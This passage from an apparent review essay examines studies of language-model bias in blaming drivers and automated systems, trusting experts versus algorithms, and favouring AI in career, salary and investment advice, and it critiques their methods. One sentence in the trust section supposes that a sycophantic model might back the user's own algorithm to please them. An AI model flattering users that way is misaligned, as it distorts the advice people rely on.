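The choice between "responsible" and "at fault" can matter just as much. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested models on patients whose smoking, drinking, drug use or diet had damaged their health. The models agreed almost completely with people about whether patients were responsible for their behaviour, but tended not to go further and assign fault. People's answers also depend on the purpose of the question. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more of the compensation.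 If a model says that an operator was "responsible" for an accident, that doesn't necessarily mean it would find the operator at fault.

### Blaming the driver or the company

*Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* (Oguz, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tests whether models blame a driver or the organisation around them. Oguz wrote 144 short news reports about crashes in cars with no automation. In each, the driver hits a tree and either dies or suffers a spinal cord injury. The driver is looking at a phone, speeding or short of sleep, and is either on a private trip or delivering food. The reports also vary the driver's age, gender and city. In April 2025, Oguz gave every report once to GPT-4o and once to DeepSeek-V3, producing 288 sets of responses.

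The first question in each chat was how to prevent similar incidents "and by whom". Of the models' 2,561 suggestions, 89.5% were actions for someone other than the driver, such as governments, employers, technology companies or road authorities. The next question was who was most responsible. The models named the driver every time for private trips, but named the delivery company in 100 of 144 cases (69.4%) for work trips.

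Oguz reads this as a failure of principle, in which models adapt their analysis to the question and scapegoat whichever party the context suggests. The stories support a more charitable reading, that the models were responding to the facts of each case. In one story a delivery driver "fell asleep at the wheel after working for 16 hours straight", and in another the driver was speeding to deliver on time, so the company contributed to both crashes. The private stories mention only the driver, so the models had hardly anyone else to name.

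The results by type of crash fit this reading. The models blamed the company in all 48 work stories about fatigue, in 41 of the 48 about speeding, and in only 11 of the 48 about phone use, where the company's role is least obvious. A human safety investigator might well give the same answers.

When a delivery driver crashed while using a phone, DeepSeek-V3 blamed the company in 9 of 12 fatal cases but in only 1 of 12 non-fatal ones, although the driver and the company had done exactly the same things. These are small numbers from single runs, but whether the driver survived shouldn't affect who is blamed. The city arguably should matter, but moving a crash from a country with very safe roads to one with very dangerous roads, for example from Stockholm to Nairobi, changed the pattern of attribution by less than one percentage point. The models seem to respond to a company that appears in the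 story but not to road conditions that a reader has to infer.

The 89.5% figure should also be interpreted with caution. The models gave about nine suggestions per response, and the driver was only one of eleven kinds of party in Oguz's classification. Drivers received 270 suggestions in total, close to one per response. A model could tell the driver to put the phone away in every response and still score about 90% on this measure. Much of the contrast between prevention and blame arises because the prevention question asked for a list and the blame question asked for a single name.

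The questions also came in the same order in every chat. After naming a culprit, the models rated six levels of the system, from government policy down to the individual, and gave the culprit's level the highest rating in all 288 cases. This could reflect stable judgement, or the preceding answer could have influenced the ratings. Oguz lists the fixed order as a limitation.

The result is still useful to someone investigating an accident. If the manager of the pumping station asked a model who was most responsible for the seized pump, they would probably get one name, whereas asking how to prevent the next one would probably get a range of measures for several parties.

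### A model that reads real crash reports

In *CRASH*, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) used a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 to analyse 2,168 reports of real accidents involving automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems. The reports date from 2021 to 2025 and come from a database of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. For each report, the model classified whether the vehicle contributed to the incident. It then assigned a primary cause, named the part of the vehicle that failed, if any, and marked whether the vehicle reacted late.

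The model attributed 69% of incidents mainly to the automated system, 27.3% to human factors and 2.8% to the environment. It attributed 1,245 incidents to perception (the vehicle failed to detect or recognise something) and 149 to planning. Together, these two categories make up 64% of all the reports.

The researchers' instructions determined much of this result in advance, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model readily blames machines. Under their rules, a moving vehicle counts as having failed if anything it did contributed to the incident, and so does any vehicle that detected or reacted to something late. A parked or stationary vehicle that another car hits from behind does not count, unless it could have avoided the collision. The prompt contains no matching rules for when a human has failed. Its only example of a system failure is a perception failure, which may have made the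 model more likely to choose that label.

Silva and colleagues wrote the rules so that the model wouldn't rely on its own, possibly biased, assumptions about liability. That is sensible in a tool for analysing crashes, but it means we can't tell from the 69% which way the model would lean without the rules.

Five researchers from the same group checked the tool's answers on 50 reports, with two reviewers for each report. An answer counted as correct if at least one reviewer accepted it.

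| What the model decided | *CRASH* | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle contributed | 86% | 54% |
| Whether it reacted late | 84% | 34% |
| Primary cause | 76% | 42% |
| Which part failed | 46% | 22% |

This test is generous to the model because the reviewers judged answers it had already given, which may have drawn them towards agreeing with it. The reviewers agreed with each other only 53% to 67% of the time. The comparison with guessing is also generous, since the answer key for the guesses consisted of answers that reviewers had accepted from *CRASH*.

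The 64% figure also depends on the model identifying which part failed, the task it performed worst. The reviewers found that up to 68% of the reports they read didn't contain enough information to identify the part. The broader finding, that the model attributed most incidents to the automated system under these rules, is more reliable.

In the Tempe crash, both the software and the safety driver failed. *CRASH* has to label one failure as the primary cause. It can record the other as secondary, but Silva and colleagues report totals only for primary causes. For accidents where both failed, a count of how often the model put the human first and the machine second, or the reverse, would be far more relevant to a pro-automation tilt than the 64% figure.

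### When both fail

None of these studies tests the suspicion behind the title question, that a model will single out the operator for blame when an operator and a machine have both made mistakes. Liu and Du's story involves shared control, but only one party causes the crash. The supermarket and bad-luck stories have one driver each, and Oguz's cars have no automation.

Results from lone drivers may not carry over to cases where a human and a machine are both involved. People tend to blame a lone machine more than a lone human, yet the participants in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* blamed the machine less when a human also erred. Models may shift in a similar way. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) examined how three models explain people's successes and failures. The models tended to attribute failure to circumstances when a story had one person in it, but all three attributed it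 to the person's own ability or effort more often when there were two. This shows that a second party can change how models explain failure, but both characters were human, so the study doesn't show whether a machine would have the same effect.

Another problem is that Chu and colleagues collected their data between July and November 2023, and OpenAI has replaced both models several times since. There seems to be no published replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 models with thousands of questions about responsibility and blame, but all the characters in its stories are human. In some of the stories, several people are at fault. In one, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two buildings to shell. The platoon leader and a soldier both know that workers are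 inside one of them, and the platoon leader picks that one. The models agreed only partly with the judgements of two psychology experts, and larger models agreed more.

If newer models do judge more like people, they may be harsh on a machine that fails alone and lenient on one that fails alongside a human, as people are. GPT-4 already resembled people more closely than GPT-3.5 did in the stories with a lone machine. This explanation is a guess, but it can be tested. If it holds, Chu and colleagues' result and the suspicion about operators could both be right.

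Papers on aviation and driving examine how models assign responsibility, but not how they do so when automation fails. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) describes a hard landing for which a model gave more weight to the pilot's control movements than to wind and airspeed. The flight data supported this, showing that the pilot had raised the nose too late and too sharply. The possible causes did not include an automated system. *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) has models divide responsibility among the road users in videos filmed from a driver's viewpoint.

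No study in cars, aviation or medicine appears to have asked a language model to divide the blame in a case where a human and a machine both err. This is least certain for medicine, because such a study could have appeared in a clinical journal.

### A test of joint error

Most of the materials for such a test already exist. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* provides two-driver crash stories, and Meier and colleagues provide cases from driving, medicine and the military, with judgements from 628 people. In their last experiment, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether the parties were humans or machines.

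Each story would have one actor who does a task and a second who should catch the first one's mistakes. In a medical version, one reads a scan, the other checks the reading, and both miss a tumour. As in any swap test, a human and a machine would switch roles while everything else stayed the same. Other versions, in which only one of them errs, would show whether the model treats joint error differently. The question about blame would name either just the human and the machine, or the human with an employer and the machine with its maker. The order of human and machine in the question would vary.

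For the stories where both err, a single number could measure the tilt. Write *H* for the blame a human receives and *M* for the blame a machine receives in the same role:

*T* = ½ [(*H*main − *M*main) + (*H*second − *M*second)].

A positive *T* means that the human gets more blame than a machine that made the same mistake. Participants' ratings in the second study of *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* give a *T* of about 17 points out of 100. A model with the same score would match people's tendency to blame the human more, and a model with a much higher score would have an additional bias of its own. That study averaged the ratings of the car and its maker, so a comparison would have to do the same. The swap test sets a stricter standard, under which *T* should be close to zero.

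Extra stories would help more than extra runs, as with different wordings of a prompt. Suppose the human's extra blame varies between stories with a standard deviation of 15 points. Ten stories would then estimate the average to within about 11 points either way, and forty to within about 5. Only the larger set could reliably distinguish a *T* of 17 from a *T* of 10.

A score of zero could also mislead, because a model that always splits blame evenly would have a *T* of zero and look perfectly fair. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents divided credit and blame for shared results, and one group of model agents chose the exact midpoint in 74% of trials. The test therefore needs some stories in which one party is plainly more at fault, for example because it had ten seconds to react and the other had one. If the model still splits the blame evenly in those stories,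 its zero on the others is not evidence of fairness.

The test should ask for one-sentence summaries as well as ratings, because most users meet the problem in a summary like the one the manager of the pumping station asked for. A second model or a human reader could record which party's failure each summary mentions first and whether it mentions the other's at all. A model might divide the blame equally when asked for numbers but still mention the supervisor's failure first in nearly every summary.

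## Whether models trust human experts or algorithms more

Trust, unlike blame, can be checked against a record of performance. In mid-2024, Bo and colleagues asked models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms and, in a second test, to bet on one or the other. The models rated human experts higher but bet on algorithms too often. In January 2026 the researchers repeated both tests on six newer models, which bet far more accurately and rated algorithms more favourably relative to human experts than the earlier models had.

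### Two experiments on people

Both tests come from research on people. For the ratings test, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) asked people how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with 26 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. People trusted the human more for 77% of the tasks. They tended to prefer algorithms for tasks they saw as objective, such as analysing data or giving directions, and humans for tasks they saw as subjective, such as hiring staff.

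*Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the same researchers' summary for marketers, reports the same split in a test with online advertisements. For dating advice, 2.1% of viewers clicked on an ad for a human adviser and 0.5% on an ad for an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%.

The betting test comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which used real money. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants used business students' applications to predict how successful the students had been. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts by themselves, an algorithm, or both, alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

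The algorithm was more accurate in all five studies, but participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the algorithm do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the algorithm fell from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale among people who had seen its mistakes. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

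Dietvorst and colleagues found that algorithm aversion is mainly a reaction to seeing an algorithm fail. Participants who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the algorithm than in themselves. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) use that term for trusting an algorithm more than an equally good person.

### Trust ratings in 2024

Bo and colleagues asked the rating question of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two models each from the Claude 3, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They added one task, predicting student performance, and collected 100 pairs of ratings per task from each model. The prompt contained no information about how well the expert or the algorithm performed.

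Every model trusted the human expert more than the algorithm on average. The gap in trust ranged from 5.14 points on a 100-point scale for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.68 for Llama 3 70B. Five of the eight models favoured the human expert in all 27 tasks, so they were more consistently averse to algorithms than people had been. The larger models had a smaller average gap than the smaller models (15.68 points against 21.16), and their gaps varied across tasks more like people's did.

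The prompts always described the human as a relevant professional, such as "a cardiologist", but the machine as just "an algorithm". The gap narrowed when the researchers called the machine an expert algorithm and widened when they called it an "LLM agent", meaning one that runs on a large language model. Every model still favoured the human in both cases, so the uneven labels explain only part of the gap.

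### Bets in 2024

The betting test used six of the tasks: predicting heart disease, reoffending, student performance, air traffic, romantic matches and film ratings. The researchers ran 200 trials for each model on each task. In every trial, one party was 90% accurate and the other was 50% accurate.

Their sample prompt has a cardiologist and an algorithm predict which of ten patients have heart disease. This is how they did:

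| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Cardiologist | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The algorithm is right about nine of the ten patients and the cardiologist about six (one more than the design calls for). They disagree about five patients, and the algorithm is right about four of those. The prompt then tells the model to bet $100 on either the algorithm or the cardiologist to get a final prediction right. A simple way to estimate each one's chance is to add one success and one failure to its record. This gives the algorithm 10/12, or 83%, and the cardiologist 7/12, or 58%, so the algorithm is the better bet. If their records were swapped, the cardiologist would be the better bet.

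The 2024 models often failed to switch away from the algorithm when it was the worse predictor. On the student and reoffending tasks, they bet on the algorithm in about 70% of trials, although it was the better predictor in only half. They favoured the algorithm least on the heart disease task, where they chose it in 52.8% of trials, the cardiologist in 34.6% and neither in the rest.

To measure the lean, Bo and colleagues used a *relative risk*, the ratio of two probabilities:

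*RR* = *P*(backs the better predictor when it is the algorithm) / *P*(backs the better predictor when it is the human).

If a model backed the algorithm in 90 of 100 trials where the algorithm was the better predictor, but backed the human in only 60 of 100 trials where the human was better, its ratio would be 1.5. The two Claude 3 models had a median ratio of 1.74. The highest ratio was 66.34, for Claude 3 Haiku on reoffending, which means Haiku backed the human in fewer than 2% of the trials where the human was better.

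The ratio was significantly above 1, favouring the algorithm, in 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, significantly below 1 in three, and not significantly different from 1 in ten. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 and Llama 3 models favoured the algorithm significantly in all six tasks, accounting for 30 of the 35. GPT-4 Turbo and the two Llama 3.1 models did so in only five of their 18 combinations.

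A ratio of 1 doesn't show whether a model chose well, so it has to be read alongside the model's accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo was usually even-handed because it picked the better predictor, while Llama 3.1 8B got the same result by betting more or less at random.

### What the two-algorithm control rules out

The layout of the prompt might have produced the lean. To check this, Bo and colleagues reran two of the tasks with an algorithm in both roles. In the reoffending task, they named the algorithms "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B", and the models chose A exactly half the time. In the student performance task, they used the random names "g31XK" and "ELeyT". GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred ELeyT, but the other models chose it 52% of the time, which was not significantly different from half.

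The researchers attribute GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference to chance, but models often favour meaningless labels. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked dozens of model versions to pick among arbitrary codes and found uneven choices in 199 of 363 tests. One version of Cohere's Command model chose the code "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list. This kind of label bias can't explain a preference that appears across five models and six tasks, but it could distort the result for a single model.

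The control makes it unlikely that the prompt's format caused the lean, but it doesn't show which difference between the expert and the algorithm did. The sample prompt opens with "We've built an algorithm and asked a cardiologist", so the algorithm belongs to the user. A sycophantic model might back it to please the user, and replacing the cardiologist with a second algorithm would remove both the human and that motive. Having a third party supply both sets of predictions would separate sycophancy from a preference for algorithms.

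### The January 2026 rerun

For the rerun, Bo and colleagues used GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. They analysed each year's bets with a logistic regression, a model that estimates how several factors affect the probability of a correct bet. Its coefficients add up to a number *x*, and the probability for a typical task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

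For the smaller models in 2024, *x* was −0.78 when the human was the better predictor, which gives a probability of 31%. When the algorithm was better, *x* rose by 2.04 to 1.26, which gives 78%. The same conversion for the other groups gives these chances of a correct bet:

| Models | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
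| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

When the human was better, the smaller 2024 models bet on the algorithm more than two-thirds of the time. By 2026, the difference between the two columns had shrunk to about five percentage points for smaller models and three for larger ones. The remaining difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

That result is weak evidence both for a lean and for its disappearance. The coefficient for a better algorithm fell only from 2.04 to 1.46, while the models' general ability to tell which record was better changed much more. Nine correct predictions against five is now an easy comparison, and a lean is hard to detect when a model is right nearly every time. Comparing records that are closer in accuracy would be a more sensitive test.

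The ratings changed direction, but only GPT-5 had a significant average gap, which favoured algorithms (*p* = 0.04). With six models tested, there is about a one in five chance of at least one result that strong by luck, so GPT-5's gap is weak evidence by itself. But all six models rated the algorithm above the human significantly more often than expected by chance.

These two findings are compatible because a model can prefer algorithms on most tasks but prefer humans by a larger margin on the rest. If it put the algorithm four points ahead on 18 tasks and eight points behind on the other nine, the average gap would be zero, even though it preferred the algorithm on two-thirds of the tasks. The newer models still tended to prefer humans for subjective tasks. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favourable views of AI in the training text may both have contributed to the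 shift, but they can't separate the two effects with their data.

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found a preference for AI, with all ten models tested favouring AI-assisted hiring over human-only hiring. The study gave the models statements in 12 languages that favoured AI-assisted hiring, and mirror-image statements that favoured human-only hiring. It scored each model by subtracting its agreement with one kind from its agreement with the other, so a model that agreed with everything would score zero.

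AI-assisted hiring still involves people, so this result is not evidence that the models would replace recruiters. There is also no record here that could show the preference to be wrong, and Guey and colleagues describe it as a systematic preference rather than a bias.

### Whether ratings and bets measure the same thing

Bo and colleagues describe the 2024 models as inconsistent because most of them rated humans higher and then bet on algorithms. Some of this inconsistency is real, but their measure exaggerates it. They divided how often a model rated the human higher by how often it bet on the human, and the median result was 2.62. The human has the better record in half the trials, so a model that always rated the human one point higher and always bet on the better record would score 1 / 0.5 = 2. That behaviour would be reasonable, because the model would show only a slight preference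 when it had no evidence and would follow the evidence when it had some.

The two tests also differ in several ways at once, including that the models see a record before they bet but not before they give ratings. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they followed the original human experiments instead of writing prompts that could be compared directly. Asking for bets without a record and ratings after one would show whether the evidence or the type of question made the difference.

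Economists often trust choices over stated opinions because a person bears the consequences of a bad choice. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments gave up real money when they bet on themselves. A language model loses nothing when it bets an imaginary $100, so its bet is better understood as an answer to a separate question than as a truer measure of its preference.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, avoided part of this problem by measuring stated trust and actual reliance in the same task. They gave GPT-4 two forecasts from sources labelled as human, machine learning or unknown, together with each source's error in the previous round. GPT-4 combined the forecasts into one and then rated its trust in each source. A source's weight depended on how close the final forecast was to its own. If the human predicted 40, the algorithm 60 and GPT-4 settled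 on 52, the human's weight would be

|60 − 52| / (|60 − 52| + |40 − 52|) = 8 / 20 = 40%.

When both sources made large errors, GPT-4 gave a source labelled human about 1.5 points less weight, out of 100, than one of unknown identity. The machine-learning label did not significantly change the weight, and neither label significantly changed the trust ratings. Feng and colleagues call the lower weight a systematic discount on human advice, but 1.5 points would rarely change a decision.

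The paper also concludes that GPT-4 penalised human errors more severely than algorithmic ones, but its figures for large errors don't support this. In that analysis, each extra unit of past error reduced the weight given to a human source by 0.289 points and to an algorithm by 0.301.

People's ratings of advisers can also differ from how they act on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and more rational than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. The human advisers weren't described as experts, so this doesn't overturn Castelo and colleagues' findings. Still, ratings from 2019 are a poor guide to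 how people see AI now, and a model that seemed human-like when compared with those ratings may not seem so when compared with new ones.

### How much depends on the word "expert"

The evidence does not show that models favour humans in ratings and machines in choices. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that one human and one other language model had given opposite answers. Neither source had a track record, and each was right equally often.

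The models seldom changed the answer they had given without advice. When they did change it and the human was a "domain expert", they moved towards the expert rather than the other language model 91% of the time on reading comprehension, 95% on questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and 81% on moral judgements. When the human was a friend of the user, the figures were only 40%, 38% and 28%, so the models usually sided with the other language model.

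In a separate experiment, the models were shown a unanimous answer from a group of nine. On reading comprehension, they followed a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it came from experts and 16.0% of the time when it came from language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

This suggests that being an expert matters more to the models than being human. The human in the 2024 trust ratings was always a specialist, so the models might well have preferred the algorithm if the alternative had been a neighbour's diagnosis. The machine's label probably matters as well, since Bajaj and Tiganj used other language models as the machine source, and the models in the 2024 ratings trusted an "LLM agent" less than a plain algorithm.

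### When a preference for algorithms is reasonable

Without a track record to compare, the sensible starting point is how well people and algorithms usually do at the task. For many predictions, this favours algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Evidence therefore supports preferring the algorithm on tasks like predicting reoffending when a model has no other information. The 2024 models' preference for the human on every task is harder to defend.

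That evidence doesn't cover all 27 tasks. The review compared forecasts, but the rated tasks also include composing a song and driving a truck. Most of the algorithms in the review were fixed statistical rules, which are quite different from a chatbot asked for advice.

A reasonable starting preference should also give way to a good record. Suppose that experience with similar cases suggests the algorithm will be right 80% of the time and the human 70%, and that a bettor treats this experience as worth *n* earlier cases for each. The bettor then sees the algorithm get five out of ten right and the human nine. The updated estimates are

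algorithm: (0.8*n* + 5) / (*n* + 10), human: (0.7*n* + 9) / (*n* + 10).

The algorithm stays ahead only if 0.1*n* is greater than 4, so *n* has to be more than 40. The bettor would have to give general knowledge about algorithms more than four times the weight of ten direct observations of this one. That is too much weight, because algorithms vary widely in quality and the prompt gives no reason to think that this one is typical.

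When the two records are closer, a preference for the algorithm is easier to justify. If the human had been right eight times and the algorithm seven, *n* would only have to exceed 10. This makes it harder to design a more sensitive betting test, because the preference would show up in close cases, where it might also be reasonable. Longer records would help. If the human is right in 70 of 100 cases and the algorithm in 60, their records are still fairly close, but the starting preference would have to count for more than 100 cases to justify a bet on the algorithm.

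## How models rank and value AI in career, study and investment advice

In the betting tests, models had track records to judge by. Someone who asks a chatbot what to study or where to put their savings usually supplies no track records, and often no options. The model has to come up with the options and judge their value itself, which leaves more room for bias.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested how models treat AI as a field when they give career, study and investment advice. The October 2026 version covers 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models put AI at or near the top of most lists of recommendations. They also overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for similar non-AI jobs, and overestimated how many people complete courses more for AI than for other computing subjects.

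### AI in top-five lists

The first experiment used 100 prompts about investments, study, careers and startups, with five questions per subject and five phrasings of each question. A typical prompt was "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" Every model answered every prompt once, which produced 1,100 lists. A list counted as including AI if any item mentioned AI, machine learning, neural networks, prompt engineering or a similar term.

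AI appeared in 75.18% of the lists, and its average position in those lists was 1.23, so it usually came first.

| Subject | Lists that include AI | Average position when included |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99.27% | 1.02 |
| Study | 98.55% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61.45% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 41.45% | 1.32 |

The share ranged from 57% for Granite-4.1-30B to 86% for Gemma-4-31B. Granite left AI out most often but ranked it nearest the top when it included it.

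Trabelsi and colleagues call this result *prominence* rather than bias, because there is no record of how often AI ought to appear in such lists. They prompted the models for the current "top", "best" or "most promising" options, and AI might well belong among them. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the pattern a bias and compared AI's average position with 3, the middle of a list of five. That comparison makes sense only if AI is no better than the other four items, which is the point in dispute.

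The choice of questions also affects the percentages. Two of the five startup questions ask for software ideas, and the word list counts any compound that begins with "AI". A suggestion like "AI-powered bookkeeping for dentists" therefore counts as AI, although the product is bookkeeping. The investment questions ask about sectors, themes, asset classes, portfolio strategies and long-term investments. AI is a plausible sector or theme, but it isn't an asset class. If AI appeared in every list of sectors and themes and in none of the others, the share would be 40%. The low figure for investment therefore may not mean the models were cautious about AI.

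All 100 prompts ask for the best of something, and this wording may also affect the answers. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), which examined models' preferences among brands, found that asking a model to "recommend" a brand shifts its answer compared with asking it to "name" one. Asking for five fields of study, without "top" or "best", would show how much of AI's prominence depends on asking for the best.

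### Salary estimates

The models' answers in the salary experiment can be compared with official filings. US employers who want to hire someone on an H-1B visa for skilled workers must file details of the job with the Department of Labor. Trabelsi and colleagues took 2,004 of these filings from 2023 to 2025, half of them for jobs with AI titles. They matched AI jobs with other jobs from the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level (one of four official steps from entry-level to fully competent). One of the tested models had sorted the titles into AI and non-AI, and a human expert agreed with its labels for 190 of the 200 titles checked.

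The models saw the job title, occupation, city, state, industry code and number of positions, but not the wage level or the employer. They then estimated the yearly salary. The researchers measured the signed error of each estimate,

*e* = 100 × (*ŵ* − *w*) / *w*,

where *ŵ* is the model's estimate and *w* is the wage on record. A positive error is an overestimate. Using errors instead of raw estimates means that a model can correctly say that an AI job pays more without appearing biased.

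The models overestimated wages for AI jobs by 11.03% on average and for the matched jobs by 3.51%. If an AI job and a matched job each had a recorded wage of $120,000, those averages would give estimates of about $133,200 and $124,200. The gap was 7.52 percentage points after adjusting for the matching, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.24 to 8.81.

All 11 models had a gap in the same direction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest, at 18.9 points, while the others ranged from 4.6 to 8.8. Without DeepSeek the average would be about 6.4 points, so the result doesn't depend on that one model.

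Matched jobs can still differ in details given to the models, such as the city, so the researchers ran a follow-up in which they changed only the job title. They took 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one non-AI job, and asked the models for estimates for each job under both titles. Switching to the AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% on average.

Some increase could be justified, because the AI jobs in these pairs had recorded wages 2.66% higher than their partners. Suppose the ordinary job pays $100,000. The AI job would then pay $102,660, but a model that estimated the first correctly and added its usual premium would say $110,170. The excess is

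1.1017 / 1.0266 − 1 = 0.0732,

or 7.32%. Dividing is better than subtracting here because both premiums are proportions of the same salary.

The earlier version of the paper, which tested 17 models, reported that proprietary models favoured AI much more than open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. The newer results don't repeat this. Changing the title raised estimates by 9.54% in the four proprietary models and 10.54% in the seven open-weight ones, and about 78% and 74% of their lists, respectively, included AI.

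### What the job title and the wage record measure

Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that the follow-up doesn't isolate the effect of the word "AI", because it replaced the entire job title. Replacing "Programmer" with "Lead Machine Learning Scientist", for example, would add seniority as well as AI. The matched jobs were at the same official wage level, but the models weren't given that level and may have inferred a different one from the title.

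*Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing this kind of swap with a neutral edit that changes a similar amount of text. In such a comparison on a set of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond the model's general sensitivity to wording. That sensitivity is unlikely to explain the salary result, since it would raise some estimates and lower others. But specialised titles of any kind might raise them. Swapping in titles such as "Cloud Security Architect" would show whether the premium is particular to AI.

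A more serious problem is that the prompt asked for a salary, but the researchers compared the answer with the *prevailing wage*. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wages* page defines this as the average pay of similarly employed workers in a specific occupation and area. Two jobs with the same occupation, area and wage level should have much the same prevailing wage, even if their titles differ or one employer pays far more. The 2.66% difference between the paired jobs may therefore mostly reflect location, since the researchers matched jobs by state but not by city.

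If employers pay machine learning engineers more than other people in the same occupation, a model that has learned this will give a higher figure, and the experiment will count the difference as an error. The researchers could easily check for this by comparing the models' existing estimates with employers' wage offers instead, since they kept only applications that state a single offered wage.

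Withholding the wage level could make a sensible model look biased in another way. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOL Proposes Rule to Increase Wage Levels for H-1B Visa*, the prevailing wage is $73,279 at the entry level and $98,987 at the next level up, though the figures vary by occupation and place. Suppose a model assigns an ordinary title a 50% chance of being at the higher level and an AI title a 75% chance. Its best wage estimates would be $86,133 and $92,560, a gap of about 7.5%.

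Those estimates would be reasonable if AI jobs tend to be at higher levels. But the researchers chose a sample in which AI and other jobs have the same levels, so the model would overestimate the salaries of the AI jobs in it. The full set of applications would show whether AI jobs tend to be at higher levels. Until someone checks, the salary experiment is good evidence that AI titles raise models' estimates, but weaker evidence that the higher estimates are wrong.

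### Counting graduates

The third experiment has a better benchmark, because the number of people who complete a programme is specific to that programme. Trabelsi and colleagues used official US data on degrees and other credentials awarded from 2022 to 2024. They compared 304 yearly totals for AI programmes with 304 for related computing programmes, such as computer science and information technology. The matched programmes were at the same level, in the same region and at institutions of similar size, and had awarded similar numbers of credentials the year before. The models were given the previous year's total and estimated the current one.

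In 209 of the 608 cases, the true number was zero. A percentage error would require dividing by zero, so the researchers used a log ratio:

*e* = log[(1 + *ŷ*) / (1 + *y*)].

Here *ŷ* is the estimated number of awards and *y* is the true number. An exact estimate gives zero. Adding one to both numbers keeps the ratio defined when a programme has no graduates. Taking the logarithm stops a few extreme ratios from dominating the average.

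After adjustment, the average error on the log scale was about 0.25 higher for AI programmes than for the others. The ratio of estimate to truth was therefore about 28% higher for them (exp(0.25) − 1; the exact figure was 28.47%).

The 28% gap doesn't mean that the models predicted 28% more graduates, because the formula gives small numbers a lot of weight. Predicting one graduate when there were none gives a ratio of 2, the same as predicting 61 when there were 30. Among programmes with no graduates, a model could produce the whole 28% gap by predicting one graduate for 36% of the AI programmes and zero for every other programme.

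The size of the gap also depends on which programmes are compared:

| Comparison | Yearly totals | Extra overestimation for AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched programmes | 608 | 28.47% | 12.80% to 46.32% |
| Only programmes with a record from the year before | 462 | 14.57% | 0.28% to 30.89% |
| Programmes at the same institution | 116 | 32.56% | 0.22% to 75.34% |
| AI and computer science only | 84 | 38.94% | 5.34% to 83.25% |

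The second row matters most because many AI programmes are new, and a new degree programme has no graduates until its first students finish. Before matching, 93% of the other programmes had a record from the previous year, compared with 73% of the AI programmes. Restricting the comparison to programmes with a record cut the gap roughly in half and left an interval that only just excludes zero. Part of the original gap may therefore come from a failure to recognise how slowly new programmes produce graduates.

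The last two comparisons give larger estimates, but they cover so few programmes that the true gap could be anywhere from slight to very large. By year, the gap was 54.49% in 2024 but not statistically significant in 2022 or 2023.

The models differed much more here than on salaries. The gap was 91.73% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 73.54% for Mistral-Medium-3.5, but it was not clearly different from zero for five of the 11 models. Without Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral-Medium-3.5, the average falls to 18.84%, which is still significant.

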